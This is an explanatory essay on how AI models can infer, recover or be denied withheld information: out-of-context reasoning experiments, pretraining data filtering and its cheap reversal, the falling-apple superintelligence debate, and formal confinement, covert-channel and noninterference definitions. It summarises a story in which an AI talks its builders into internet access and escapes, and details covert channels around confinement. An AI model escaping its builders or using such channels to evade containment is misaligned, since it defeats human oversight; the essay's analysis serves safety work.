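Treutlein and colleagues also trained some models on the results of single flips of coins with a 70% bias, and others on single flips of coins with an 80% bias. If the two biases are equally likely, one flip provides about 0.01 bits of information about which bias a coin has, and even an ideal statistician needs at least 122 flips to identify it correctly 90% of the time.

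When asked to choose between the two figures, all the models preferred 80%, but those trained on the 80% coins preferred it more strongly. The researchers used this difference to correctly identify which coins a model had seen for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4. A reviewer who read the training examples one at a time would have found nothing to remove.

The city result depended on the cities being famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even if the researchers included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers therefore used only large, well-known cities in the main experiment, and the 56% would probably be lower for obscure ones. A model trained on the permit files might likewise place the refuge in the best-known building near the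 bus station.

Results were also poor when the hidden information had no name like "City 50337". In one task, the models had to identify which two of five arithmetic rules had produced their training examples. They beat the baseline but usually got the answer wrong. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models at the time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Real training data is far more mixed than thousands of examples about five cities, which could make an inference harder but could also provide more kinds of evidence.

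Later studies found related abilities. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), some models fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risky, although their training examples didn't describe them that way. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines how models use facts from earlier training to explain later examples. For instance, a model that had learned that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German might attribute later German answers to Pangolin.

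### Facts that a model fails to combine

Models often fail to combine two facts even when they have learned both. Suppose the permit files show that a charity called Larch House runs the refuge, and another document lists Larch House as the owner of 14 Mill Lane. A model might answer a question about either fact correctly but fail to give the refuge's address. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies of such failures. In some cases, the model's early layers identified the link between the two facts (here, Larch House), but later layers didn't use it.

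Zhang and Chen (2026) studied this with artificial facts in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. A standard model answered almost none of the two-step questions whose linking entity had not appeared in any two-step training example. Two versions of a new design answered nearly all of them when trained only to predict the answers. But when Zhang and Chen trained the new design to predict every word, as developers train ordinary language models, its accuracy on these questions rose and then fell.

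GPT-3.5 often answered the food questions correctly, even though they also required more than one step, from City 50337 to France to a French dish. One likely reason is that its original training data had plenty of text connecting Paris, France and French food. The training data would have no such text about a charity mentioned only in two local documents.

These failures offer less protection against models that can reason in writing. Once a model has written that Larch House runs the refuge, it only has to recall what Larch House owns.

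### Old bird names and the 19th century

Fine-tuning can also affect answers on subjects that the training examples never mention. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were from the 19th century on other subjects too. Such a model might describe the telegraph as a recent invention.

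A plausible explanation is that two habits fit the training examples equally well. The model could write like a 19th-century author or like a modern assistant that uses old names for birds, and both habits would produce the same bird names. But in the text the model first learned from, old bird names appear mostly in old books, alongside old ideas about other subjects. Writing like those books may therefore require a smaller change to the weights than learning a special rule for birds.

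The model in this experiment adopted a 19th-century perspective rather than learning new facts. A list of bird names contains no information about telegraphs, so what the model wrote about 19th-century technology must have come from its earlier training. In the city experiment, by contrast, the models learned which city each code stood for, which they had not known before.

Answering as if it were in an earlier era doesn't make a model ignorant of later events either. Fine-tuning on bird names shouldn't erase what the model learned about the 20th century, and a different prompt might bring that information out. A model trained only on old text should contain much less information about later events. If the county fine-tuned its model on permit files from the 1980s, the model might give outdated advice on other subjects while still having the current rules in its weights.

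The same effect could let somebody change a model's general behaviour with training examples that look harmless.

### Filtering out a whole subject

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter to remove weapons-related biology from training data, a much larger target than an address. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, then tested them with questions about related but less dangerous material.

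The filtering software flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which together made up 8.42% of the main training set. Other versions passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which put some of them back. Even the filter that used the most computing added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

| Filter | Hazard-related questions, multiple choice | Hazard-related questions, each answer rated separately | General tests |
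|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with the classifier in the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either set of hazard-related questions. The filtered models scored about the same when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, and about ten points higher when they could compare the answers.

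Those ten points don't necessarily mean that the models had hazardous information. On the original version of the multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may have remained. The models could also have inferred some answers from the biology still in their training data. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but the models scored near chance when they couldn't compare the options, which makes clues in the options more likely.

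No filter catches everything. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that removed more than 8% of the training data. It caught 98% of the unwanted text, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. At those rates, in a collection of 100 million documents, the filter would remove about 4.5 million harmless ones and miss about 70,000 unwanted ones.

Developers can instead train the model so that unwanted information collects in a particular set of weights, then delete those weights. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, such methods can work even if the developer has identified only half of the harmful examples.

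### Stray phrases and larger models

A model can learn something from a few words in an otherwise harmless document. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, some of which contained short French quotations. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the model learned basic French from these quotations. A filter that keeps or removes whole documents has to either leave such phrases in or discard a lot of useful English with them.

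Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. In another, the researchers replaced them with a blank marker.

A model with 1.8 billion weights trained on text with these blanks predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not do noticeably worse on other subjects.

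Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same with models trained on protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models trained on the filtered and unfiltered data, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

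In these comparisons, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with size, but a larger filtered model can still be better at the removed subject than a smaller one. On one prediction task with viral proteins, the filtered protein models gained 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered models did, although this estimate is uncertain (13–60%). On other proteins, they gained 99% as much. The larger filtered models were apparently better at applying patterns from the remaining proteins to the missing ones. This version of the filter had left in the non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

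The growing gap between filtered and unfiltered models is less reassuring than it seems if a developer cares mainly about whether the filtered model can answer a dangerous question at all.

### Training the subject back in

Someone with access to a model's weights can train it on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text and found that their filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore any of the missing information, but it quickly weakened the added safeguards.

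A likely reason for the difference is that safeguards added afterwards mostly suppress information that is still in the weights, so a little training can bring it back. A filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time.

Still, 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the models' original training data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien's filter would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable text were available. In their own experiment, restoring the largest protein model's performance on viral proteins cost about $80.

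The text could cost much more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the data sets and tests they used, which cover fairly harmless material, cost more than $200,000 to make. They expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble, but they did not measure how much of it someone would need.

Developers may be able to make retraining slower. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model on medical articles, a billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as one trained only on filtered text. If cost rose in proportion to the amount of text, a $100 attack would cost $2,000, which many organisations could still afford.

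On an isolated network, only somebody who can change the weights can restore a subject this way, and they may do it by accident. If the county fine-tunes its model on a new batch of permit files and forgets to delete the refuge's address from them, the earlier deletion will no longer protect the address.

### Putting the information in a prompt

Supplying the missing information in the context is much easier because it requires no training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the summary in the context. With the summary, both filtered and unfiltered models did well.

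The researchers could largely prevent this with circuit breaking, a training technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The model then has trouble using text on that subject, even when the text contains the answer. But none of their models withstood a combination of further training and supplied text. Circuit breaking would also be a poor choice for the refuge's address, because the clerk who handles the refuge's applications needs the model to read the address.

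Filtering facts out of training data can work well alongside deliberately supplying them later. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive information out of a model's weights and let trusted users retrieve it from a database. Similarly, software on classified networks checks an analyst's permissions before it retrieves a report.

*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a model cannot produce information missing from its original training unless later training explicitly teaches it or someone provides it in context. The city experiment suggests an exception, since the later training never stated which city a code stood for.

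A model can infer removed information from the data that remains, or a prompt or document can supply it again, and the county would need a different check for each. If the model infers the refuge's address during training, the address becomes part of its weights and could appear in an answer to any user. The county could test for this by asking the model for the address many times and comparing its answers with those of a copy that was not trained on the permit files. If the model does better than the copy, the county could remove more of the clues, but that would also remove useful information about fences and lighting.

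With resupply, the address reaches the model in a particular document. If a clerk uploads the refuge's latest fence application, the model can use the address while the application is in its context, no matter how thoroughly the county cleaned the training data. Restricting who can upload or retrieve the application would help, but the clerk could still type the address into a question.

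## How much an ideal reasoner could learn from very little input

A model could perhaps work out where the refuge is from a fence, some security lights and a ten-minute walk to the bus station. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks a good enough reasoner could infer much more from much less information. He made the argument in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, which he interrupts to make a claim about a falling apple.

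### The flickering stars

In the story, the average IQ is 140, and one person in a thousand has the potential to be an Einstein. One night, stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. The timing is regular only for observers on Earth. Scientists record each change as a bit, and when the changes stop after about a month and a half, they have 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256).

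The bits form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell. After years of analysis, two main theories remain. In one, the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step by fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits fit only the five-dimensional theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate.

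Over the following millennia, people work out the senders' physics and psychology, talk them into granting internet access, and have tiny machines built in the senders' world. The senders live so slowly that all this takes only three of their days after they begin speaking to humanity. The humans represent an AI and the senders its builders.

Yudkowsky then applies the idea to our own world, claiming that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. It might consider general relativity from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time.

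One frame gives the apple's position, two give its speed and three give its acceleration. At 30 frames per second, the apple falls about 1.1 centimetres further in each interval than in the one before. The reasoner would have to guess the scale, since the frames contain only pixels.

### Weighing every hypothesis

Yudkowsky's standard of perfection is Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs the data. Before any data arrive, a program h that is L(h) bits long gets a weight proportional to:

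2^(−L(h))

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple hypotheses start with more weight. As data come in, the reasoner discards every program whose output doesn't match the data and predicts the next bit from the programs that remain.

Suppose the data so far are 01010101. One program prints "01" forever. Another prints "01" four times and then only zeros, and is 12 bits longer, so it has 1/4,096 of the first program's weight. If the next bit is 0, both programs still fit the data and the ratio of their weights stays the same, but the bit after that will rule out one of them.

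### What n bits can distinguish

A message of n bits has 2ⁿ possible forms, so it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ hypotheses. This limit is very loose. A line of 40 characters usually takes up 320 bits on a disk, so its limit is 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶ hypotheses, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For the first grid in the story, the limit is a number with about 1.26 million digits.

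Yudkowsky accepts that a limit exists and describes it one bit at a time: a further bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of p predict a 1 and the rest predict a 0. The reasoner will see a 1 with probability p, which eliminates 1 − p, or a 0 with probability 1 − p, which eliminates p. The expected loss is:

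p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is largest when p is 1/2, where it equals 1/2. It is only about 2% if the reasoner was already 99% sure of the next bit.

He complains that people hear "there is a limit" and assume the limit must be close to what humans manage. The arithmetic supports him on this point, but it gives only the maximum number of hypotheses a message could distinguish, and a particular message may not distinguish the ones that matter.

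### Redundancy, identical predictions and search

Real data are repetitive. In the story, only 7 of the second 32 bits differ from the corresponding bits in the first 32. If each bit independently had a 7/32 chance of differing from the corresponding bit in the previous group, it would supply about 0.76 bits of information, and a group of 32 would supply about 24. Neighbouring pixels and successive frames in a video are often much more alike than that.

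Even data without any repetition can fail to separate two hypotheses. Bayes' rule gives the effect of data D on the odds between hypotheses A and B:

odds after D = odds before D × P(D given A) / P(D given B)

If A and B give the data the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Philosophers call this underdetermination. It is unavoidable with a short input, because there are infinitely many programs but only 2ⁿ messages of n bits, so many programs must produce the same message. Even after the first grid, which has more than four million bits, Yudkowsky's scientists are left with two theories and need new data to choose between them.

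The bound also ignores computation. A computer that had tested a billion billion programs every second since the Big Bang would by now have finished all programs of up to about 117 bits, which is less than 15 characters of code. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction in full. Yudkowsky presents it only as a formalism. These obstacles apply to searching through every possible program. Einstein didn't find general relativity that way, so they don't rule out a quicker route to a particular theory.

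### The case against the falling apple

The most thorough reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He grants that the first image would rule out an enormous number of possible worlds, that two images of a slightly rotated apple could reveal solid objects in three dimensions, and that a third could show that motion changes over time. He also grants that the reasoner would have no trouble with the mathematics of gravity.

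His first objection is that returns diminish quickly. Once 20 frames have shown a constant acceleration, the 21st adds almost nothing. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on produces plenty of data but hardly any information.

He then points out that falling apples look like evidence against Newton. According to Newton's law, all masses attract one another, but two apples on a webcam fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of:

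F = Gm₁m₂/r² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

Dividing the attraction by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's figure is about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, or roughly a millionth of a pixel if a pixel covers a millimetre. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the attraction. More footage wouldn't reliably average out the breeze's effect, because two apples side by side may also change the airflow in a way that draws them together.

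Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, using a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air. titotal argues that nobody makes such a measurement by accident.

Several other theories explain the video at least as well as Newton's. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, the apples might have a hidden property like electric charge, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Even a reasoner who settled on attraction between masses would still have to establish that it weakens with the square of the distance. Under Newton's law, gravity gets stronger by about 3 parts in 10 million over a one-metre fall, which no webcam could detect. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories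 differ by even less, about one part in a billion.

titotal also supplied two pictures, an apple and some grass, and invited readers to think about how a superintelligence could get general relativity from them. He later revealed that both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

### Replies to titotal

Some readers objected that the trick proves little, because real footage contains much more than a falling object, including shadows, reflections and light bent by drops of water. A reasoner might work out the laws of electromagnetism from the behaviour of light, and then relativity, without using the fall at all. titotal had considered a similar suggestion and replied that recovering the colours of the light wouldn't help a reasoner with no concept of temperature, which determines the spectrum of a glowing object.

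A few pictures help identify general relativity only if their data are more probable under it than under its rivals. Others have argued that the pictures would be enough because they contain megabytes, while a program for general relativity might take up less than a kilobyte. This argument repeats the mistake of treating the 2ⁿ bound as a guarantee.

The argument from light is harder to dismiss, because nobody can list everything a real image correlates with. But a webcam typically records the brightness of each colour in 256 steps, and rounding would nearly always erase an effect of one part in a billion.

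Titotal's list of rivals also has a weakness, because the accelerating spaceship is close to the thought experiment that led Einstein to general relativity. He imagined a physicist in an accelerating lift in space and concluded that the physicist could not tell acceleration from gravity. This idea predicts that two apples of different mass will fall together. In Newton's theory, they fall together only because the mass that resists a push happens to equal the mass that gravity acts on, which the theory doesn't explain. So the video contains a hint of general relativity, though not one that rules out Newton's theory.

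### Considering a theory and confirming it

The disagreement is partly about what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes him to mean that the reasoner would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high probability after one frame of the apple and one of the grass. Yudkowsky wrote only that the reasoner would be considering general relativity.

The weaker claim is true but nearly empty if read literally. Solomonoff induction gives every computable hypothesis some weight before it receives any input, so general relativity would be under consideration before the first frame. A more interesting reading is that a finite but very able reasoner would think of the theory early. Yudkowsky's best argument for this is that Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it, so the idea didn't require astronomical data.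 That seems plausible, though it depends more on the reasoner's mathematical ability than on what it sees of the apple.

Confirming general relativity would take far more evidence than the webcam supplies. Suppose the shortest program for general relativity is 1,000 bits longer than one that simply makes things accelerate downwards at a constant rate. General relativity then starts with 2^(−1000) of the simpler program's weight. If the frames fit both equally well, that ratio stays the same however many frames the reasoner sees. To make up the difference, the reasoner would need at least 1,000 bits of evidence favouring general relativity, and the webcam supplies practically none.

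Which theory counts as simple also depends on the reasoner's starting assumptions. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes weighting theories by how well they agree with principles that physicists have already tested. This method would have strongly disfavoured general relativity in 1900 but favoured it by 1915, because the established principles had changed. Solomonoff induction has a similar problem, because a program's length depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters less as data accumulate, but with three frames it could decide how the theories rank.

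Human physicists can also go decades without the data to choose between theories. They have detailed candidates for a quantum theory of gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experimental results that show which is right. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) argues that an AI could add a candidate, perhaps a better one, but the new theory would still need testing against data nobody has collected yet.

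Yudkowsky is right that human performance is a poor guide to how much information an input contains, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger idea that enough intelligence can replace a missing observation.

### Why a trained language model is a different case

A current commercial model can explain general relativity immediately after being shown a picture of a falling apple. The picture contributes almost nothing to the explanation, because the theory was already in the model's weights.

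An input to a trained model often only has to select from possibilities the model has already learned. If a model has learned 1,000 named theories in physics, picking one takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). The two letters "GR" might be enough. A reasoner that had never encountered the theory would need a description of it or evidence for it, which could take thousands of bits. Similarly, "hook turn" could point GPT-4 to Melbourne because training had already connected the two. A limit on bits per session would therefore restrict an untrained reasoner much more than a trained model.

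Yudkowsky's humans also have a head start, since they already know about vector spaces, statistics and centuries of physics when they see the first grid. But they go on to invent theories that nobody on Earth had thought of, and it is less clear that language models can. When the right answer is unfamiliar, a model may choose a familiar one instead, as GPT-3.5 did when it mistook Ankara for Istanbul.

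According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models can choose the best explanation from a set of known candidates, as a doctor does with a list of diseases. But he thinks they cannot invent a cause that no one has yet put into words, and he considers this a basic limitation.

Zahavy's example is general relativity. Systems that learn by reducing their errors need an error to reduce, and Newton's theory had almost none. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Zahavy expects that an AI of the time would also have proposed a planet. But he thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's starting assumptions.

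Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, also think that AI systems cannot find the right questions and principles for a new theory. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They put general relativity in the last group and mark AI's contributions to that group with a question mark.

### The 1911 test

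Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an experiment relevant to Zahavy's argument. He suggests training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and checking whether it can arrive at general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He made the proposal at an AI conference in New Delhi and expects a system to pass within the next decade, according to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026).

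This is a much easier task than the apple. Text from before 1911 contains centuries of physics and astronomy, including the drift in Mercury's orbit, which Urbain Le Verrier had reported in 1859. A model that came up with general relativity could check it against that figure. For each orbit, the theory predicts an extra rotation of:

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here M is the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. Astronomers knew all these values by 1911. The formula gives about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the drift over a century is 43 arcseconds (titotal gives 38). This matches the observed drift, according to Science 2.0, and nothing in the theory had to be adjusted to produce it. Testing a prediction about something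 new would have had to wait for the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight.

The choice of 1911 also means the training text could contain part of the answer. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and his idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907. A model trained on those papers would already have one of the starting assumptions that Zahavy considers out of reach, so passing the test wouldn't necessarily prove him wrong. An English-only corpus might leave the papers out, since Einstein wrote them in German.

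### Vintage models and the risk of leaks

Levine and colleagues quote Hassabis's question in their announcement of talkie but don't report testing it. The model would be unsuitable anyway, because its training text runs to the end of 1930, long after general relativity became famous.

If today's vintage models failed, that would be weak evidence about language models in general. GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM, whose training cutoffs are early enough or nearly so, did poorly even on school science questions.

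If a model trained only on text from before general relativity derived the theory, the result would be hard to trust, because later text might have leaked into the training data. The Royal Society founded its *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665 and printed the results of the 1919 eclipse there in 1920. If a catalogue dated every volume to the journal's founding year, as happened with the *House Journal*, a date filter would let the eclipse report through. A single sentence describing gravity as the curvature of space and time could give the model the step that took Einstein years, and a broad leak test could easily miss it.

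Researchers can also leak information, because they know the answer. A researcher who asks in a prompt whether gravity and acceleration might be the same thing reveals the central idea. Researchers can also leak information by choosing among answers. If a researcher draws 1,000 answers and publishes the best one, that choice can add at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of the researcher's own knowledge.

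Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter procedure in *The Einstein Test*. A developer first submits the system's design and training method to a testing team. An expert committee then chooses a past breakthrough and supplies a data set of what people knew before it. The developer therefore can't tune the system towards general relativity in particular. The data must exclude everything learned after the discovery, which they call "obviously nontrivial" to arrange.

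Researchers can avoid using old texts by inventing a world with different laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) cites Hassabis's proposal but tests current models in such worlds. It divides the path from observations to a new theory into four steps and scores each separately. Because the laws are newly invented, they cannot leak into the training data through a misdated journal. A model could still succeed by adapting a theory it learned in training, so the invented laws have to differ from real physics in more than their constants.

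## Definitions of isolation that can be tested

An intelligence agency and a researcher who runs the 1911 test could both call their model isolated but mean different things. The agency would mean that its reports can't leak out, while the researcher would mean that the model has no access to Einstein's theory. Computer scientists wrote precise definitions for requirements like these between 1973 and 1982, when many people often shared one large computer. An engineer can check an AI system against those definitions.

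### Confinement

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The program's owner may have written it to pass the data back. Confining the program means running it so that it can't send information to anyone except the customer.

Lampson listed ways a program might get around this. It could store the data until its owner next ran the program, write them to a file, or encode them in the bill. It could also alternate between calculating and using the disk, so that another program on the same computer could detect the changes in speed. He used the term "covert channels" for routes like this last one, which were not designed to carry information.

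Any program would be confined if it kept no memory from one use to the next and never called another program. Lampson considered this impractical, because even reading a file involves the operating system. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Confinement restricts only the data that leaves a program. The customer may give the program anything, and confinement is meant to make that safe. A language model could therefore read every newspaper each morning and still be confined.

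Covert channels can also carry information into an isolated system. If a model can measure how fast its server is running, a program on the same machine could send the model information by slowing the server down in a pattern.

### Integrity

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which the research organisation MITRE produced for the US Air Force, describes policies that restrict what a program may read. The best-known policy is usually called the Biba model, after the paper's author, Kenneth Biba. He was worried about sabotage, such as somebody tampering with a database of roads so that a program that used it to plan military transport could fail in an emergency.

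Every file and program gets an integrity level, which for a file depends on how much damage tampering could do. Under the strict policy, a program may read a file only if:

level(file) ≥ level(program)

It may change a file only if:

level(file) ≤ level(program)

Each program reads at its own level or above and writes at its own level or below, so information can't get from a low-level file into a higher one, even through a long series of programs. The drawback is that a program can't read many of the files on the computer.

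A second policy, the low-water mark, lets a program read anything but lowers the program's level to that of the lowest file it has read. The program may then be unable to change files it needs for its work, and the only remedy is to restart it.

These levels measure how trustworthy information is, not how recent it is. The planning office could give the highest level to the county's official gazette, which might contain news from that morning.

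An operator could adapt the low-water mark to dates, however. Each file would have a label with the date of the latest information in it, and each session would have a date too:

date(session) = the latest of date(weights) and the dates of all inputs so far

A model with a 2024 cutoff that reads one file from 2019 and another from March 2026 would be in a session dated March 2026. Backtesting software could refuse to score any forecast from a session dated after the question opened. But this works only if the date labels are accurate. MITRE raises the same concern about integrity levels, and the volume of the *House Journal* that a catalogue had filed under 1789 would have passed the date check.

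### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a definition that covers both directions. In their model, a computer receives a sequence of commands from its users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would never change what the second group sees.

Let w be a sequence of commands, w − G the same sequence without the commands of group G, and view(u, w) what user u sees after w. Then G doesn't interfere with u if, for every possible w:

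view(u, w) = view(u, w − G)

A group is isolated if it doesn't interfere with anyone outside it and nobody outside interferes with it.

Whether the planning office's chatbot meets this definition depends on whose commands the engineer deletes. If G is everybody on the internet, an air-gapped chatbot meets it, because none of their commands reach the server and deleting them changes nothing. But a clerk who has read the news can type it into a question, which remains in the sequence after the deletion. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users presumably get information from outside the system, but don't attempt to describe it.

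The chatbot can behave identically whatever happens outside only if G includes the clerk, and it must then ignore the clerk's messages. If the clerk uploads the Hill Street application and asks whether anything is missing, a useful reply depends on whether the application has a signature. Noninterference requires the same reply in both cases, so the reply must either be wrong in one of them or not mention the signature. The same argument applies to any fact the system doesn't already have, because an input about the world is useful only if it changes what the system does, and any such change breaks noninterference.

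A weaker policy in the same paper, channel control, is more practical. It lets two groups communicate, but only through a listed set of commands. The planning office's list might contain the text of the clerk's message and nothing else. To test this, an engineer would keep the text fixed and vary everything else, including the time of day, the clerk's login name and the load on the server. If the replies change, the system has an unlisted channel. (Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the engineer would also have to fix the random numbers or compare large samples of replies.)

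This test compares runs of the same model, so it can't detect what is already in the weights. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean re-examined noninterference and concluded that a proper treatment of causes has to count programs as explicit inputs. For an AI system, that would make the weights an input too.

### An informed adviser and an ignorant one

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss an "Oracle AI", which acts only by answering questions. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

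The operators of an oracle have reasons both to inform it and to keep it ignorant. Suppose the county asks one whether to close an old bridge. A good answer depends on the inspection reports, the traffic figures and the budget. But those papers also show which official makes the decision and what worries them, and a system with bad aims could use this to write a manipulative answer. Without the papers, the system can give only general advice about old bridges.

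The conflict is milder for some questions than for others. An oracle that checks mathematical proofs needs no current news, so keeping it ignorant barely reduces its usefulness. For the bridge, the county could remove the names from the reports and keep the measurements. But it can't remove all the information and still get advice about this particular bridge, so it needs a way to measure how much it lets in.

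### Mutual information

Let W be some fact about the world, such as which of eight firms will collapse, and X the input that a system receives. H(W) is the uncertainty about W in bits. The mutual information between them is:

I(W; X) = H(W) − H(W given X)

The mutual information I(W; X) is the average number of bits by which seeing X reduces the uncertainty about W. The 0.60 bits that the order of the search results supplied about the eight firms is an example. If I(W; X) is zero, each possible input has the same probability whichever firm is going to collapse.

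Mutual information measures correlation, so it doesn't show how the correlation arose. Two clerks who read the same newspaper have a lot of mutual information, even if they have never spoken to each other. McLean draws a similar distinction when he argues that Nondeducibility, an earlier theory of information flow, is really a theory of information sharing.

A standard result, the data-processing inequality, limits what a system can do with its input. If the reply Y depends on W only through X, then:

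I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

Anyone who has X could run the system on it and obtain Y, so Y contains no information about W that isn't already in X. A more capable model may extract more of that information, as GPT-4 did with the hook turn, but it can't add any.

A trained model also has its weights, and perhaps a retrieval corpus. Call everything it already has K. Its total information about W is then:

I(W; X and K) = I(W; K) + I(W; X given K)

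The last term can be larger than I(W; X). Suppose an official tosses a fair coin and files the result in the retrieval corpus. If the coin lands heads, "blue" will mean that the county has granted an appeal and "red" that it has refused. If it lands tails, the meanings are reversed. When both outcomes of the appeal are equally likely, neither the message "blue" nor the coin result alone contains any information about the appeal, but a system that has both can work out the outcome, which is one bit of information.

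It is therefore risky to judge an input by what it seems to mean. Counting the possible inputs is safer. If X can take only N different values, then whatever the fact and whatever the system already has:

I(W; X given K) ≤ log₂ N

### Sixteen fixed questions

Suppose the planning office replaces free typing with a menu of 16 fixed questions. The clerk picks one, and the software sends the model only its number. Each choice can supply at most log₂ 16, or 4, bits. A sequence of 1,000 choices can therefore supply at most 4,000 bits, the same size as about 500 letters stored as plain text.

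In practice, the choices would supply less. If clerks pick one question half the time and the other 15 equally often, a choice has an uncertainty of:

(1/2) × log₂ 2 + (1/2) × log₂ 30 ≈ 2.95 bits

Even that is only an upper limit on what the choice reveals about the world. If a clerk picked each question by rolling a 16-sided die, the choice would provide 4 bits about the roll and no information about anything else.

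The 4-bit limit holds only if the software receives nothing but the number. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* describes timing channels, which carry information through when something happens. If the software records the minute a question arrives during a 480-minute working day, the arrival time can add up to log₂ 480, or about 8.9, bits, more than twice as much as the question itself.

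The order of the inputs can also carry information. The 4,000 bits already include the order of the questions, because 16¹⁰⁰⁰ counts every possible sequence. If the clerk also attaches the same ten standard forms to every session, their contents add no information, but their order could add up to 21.8 bits, because ten forms can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways.

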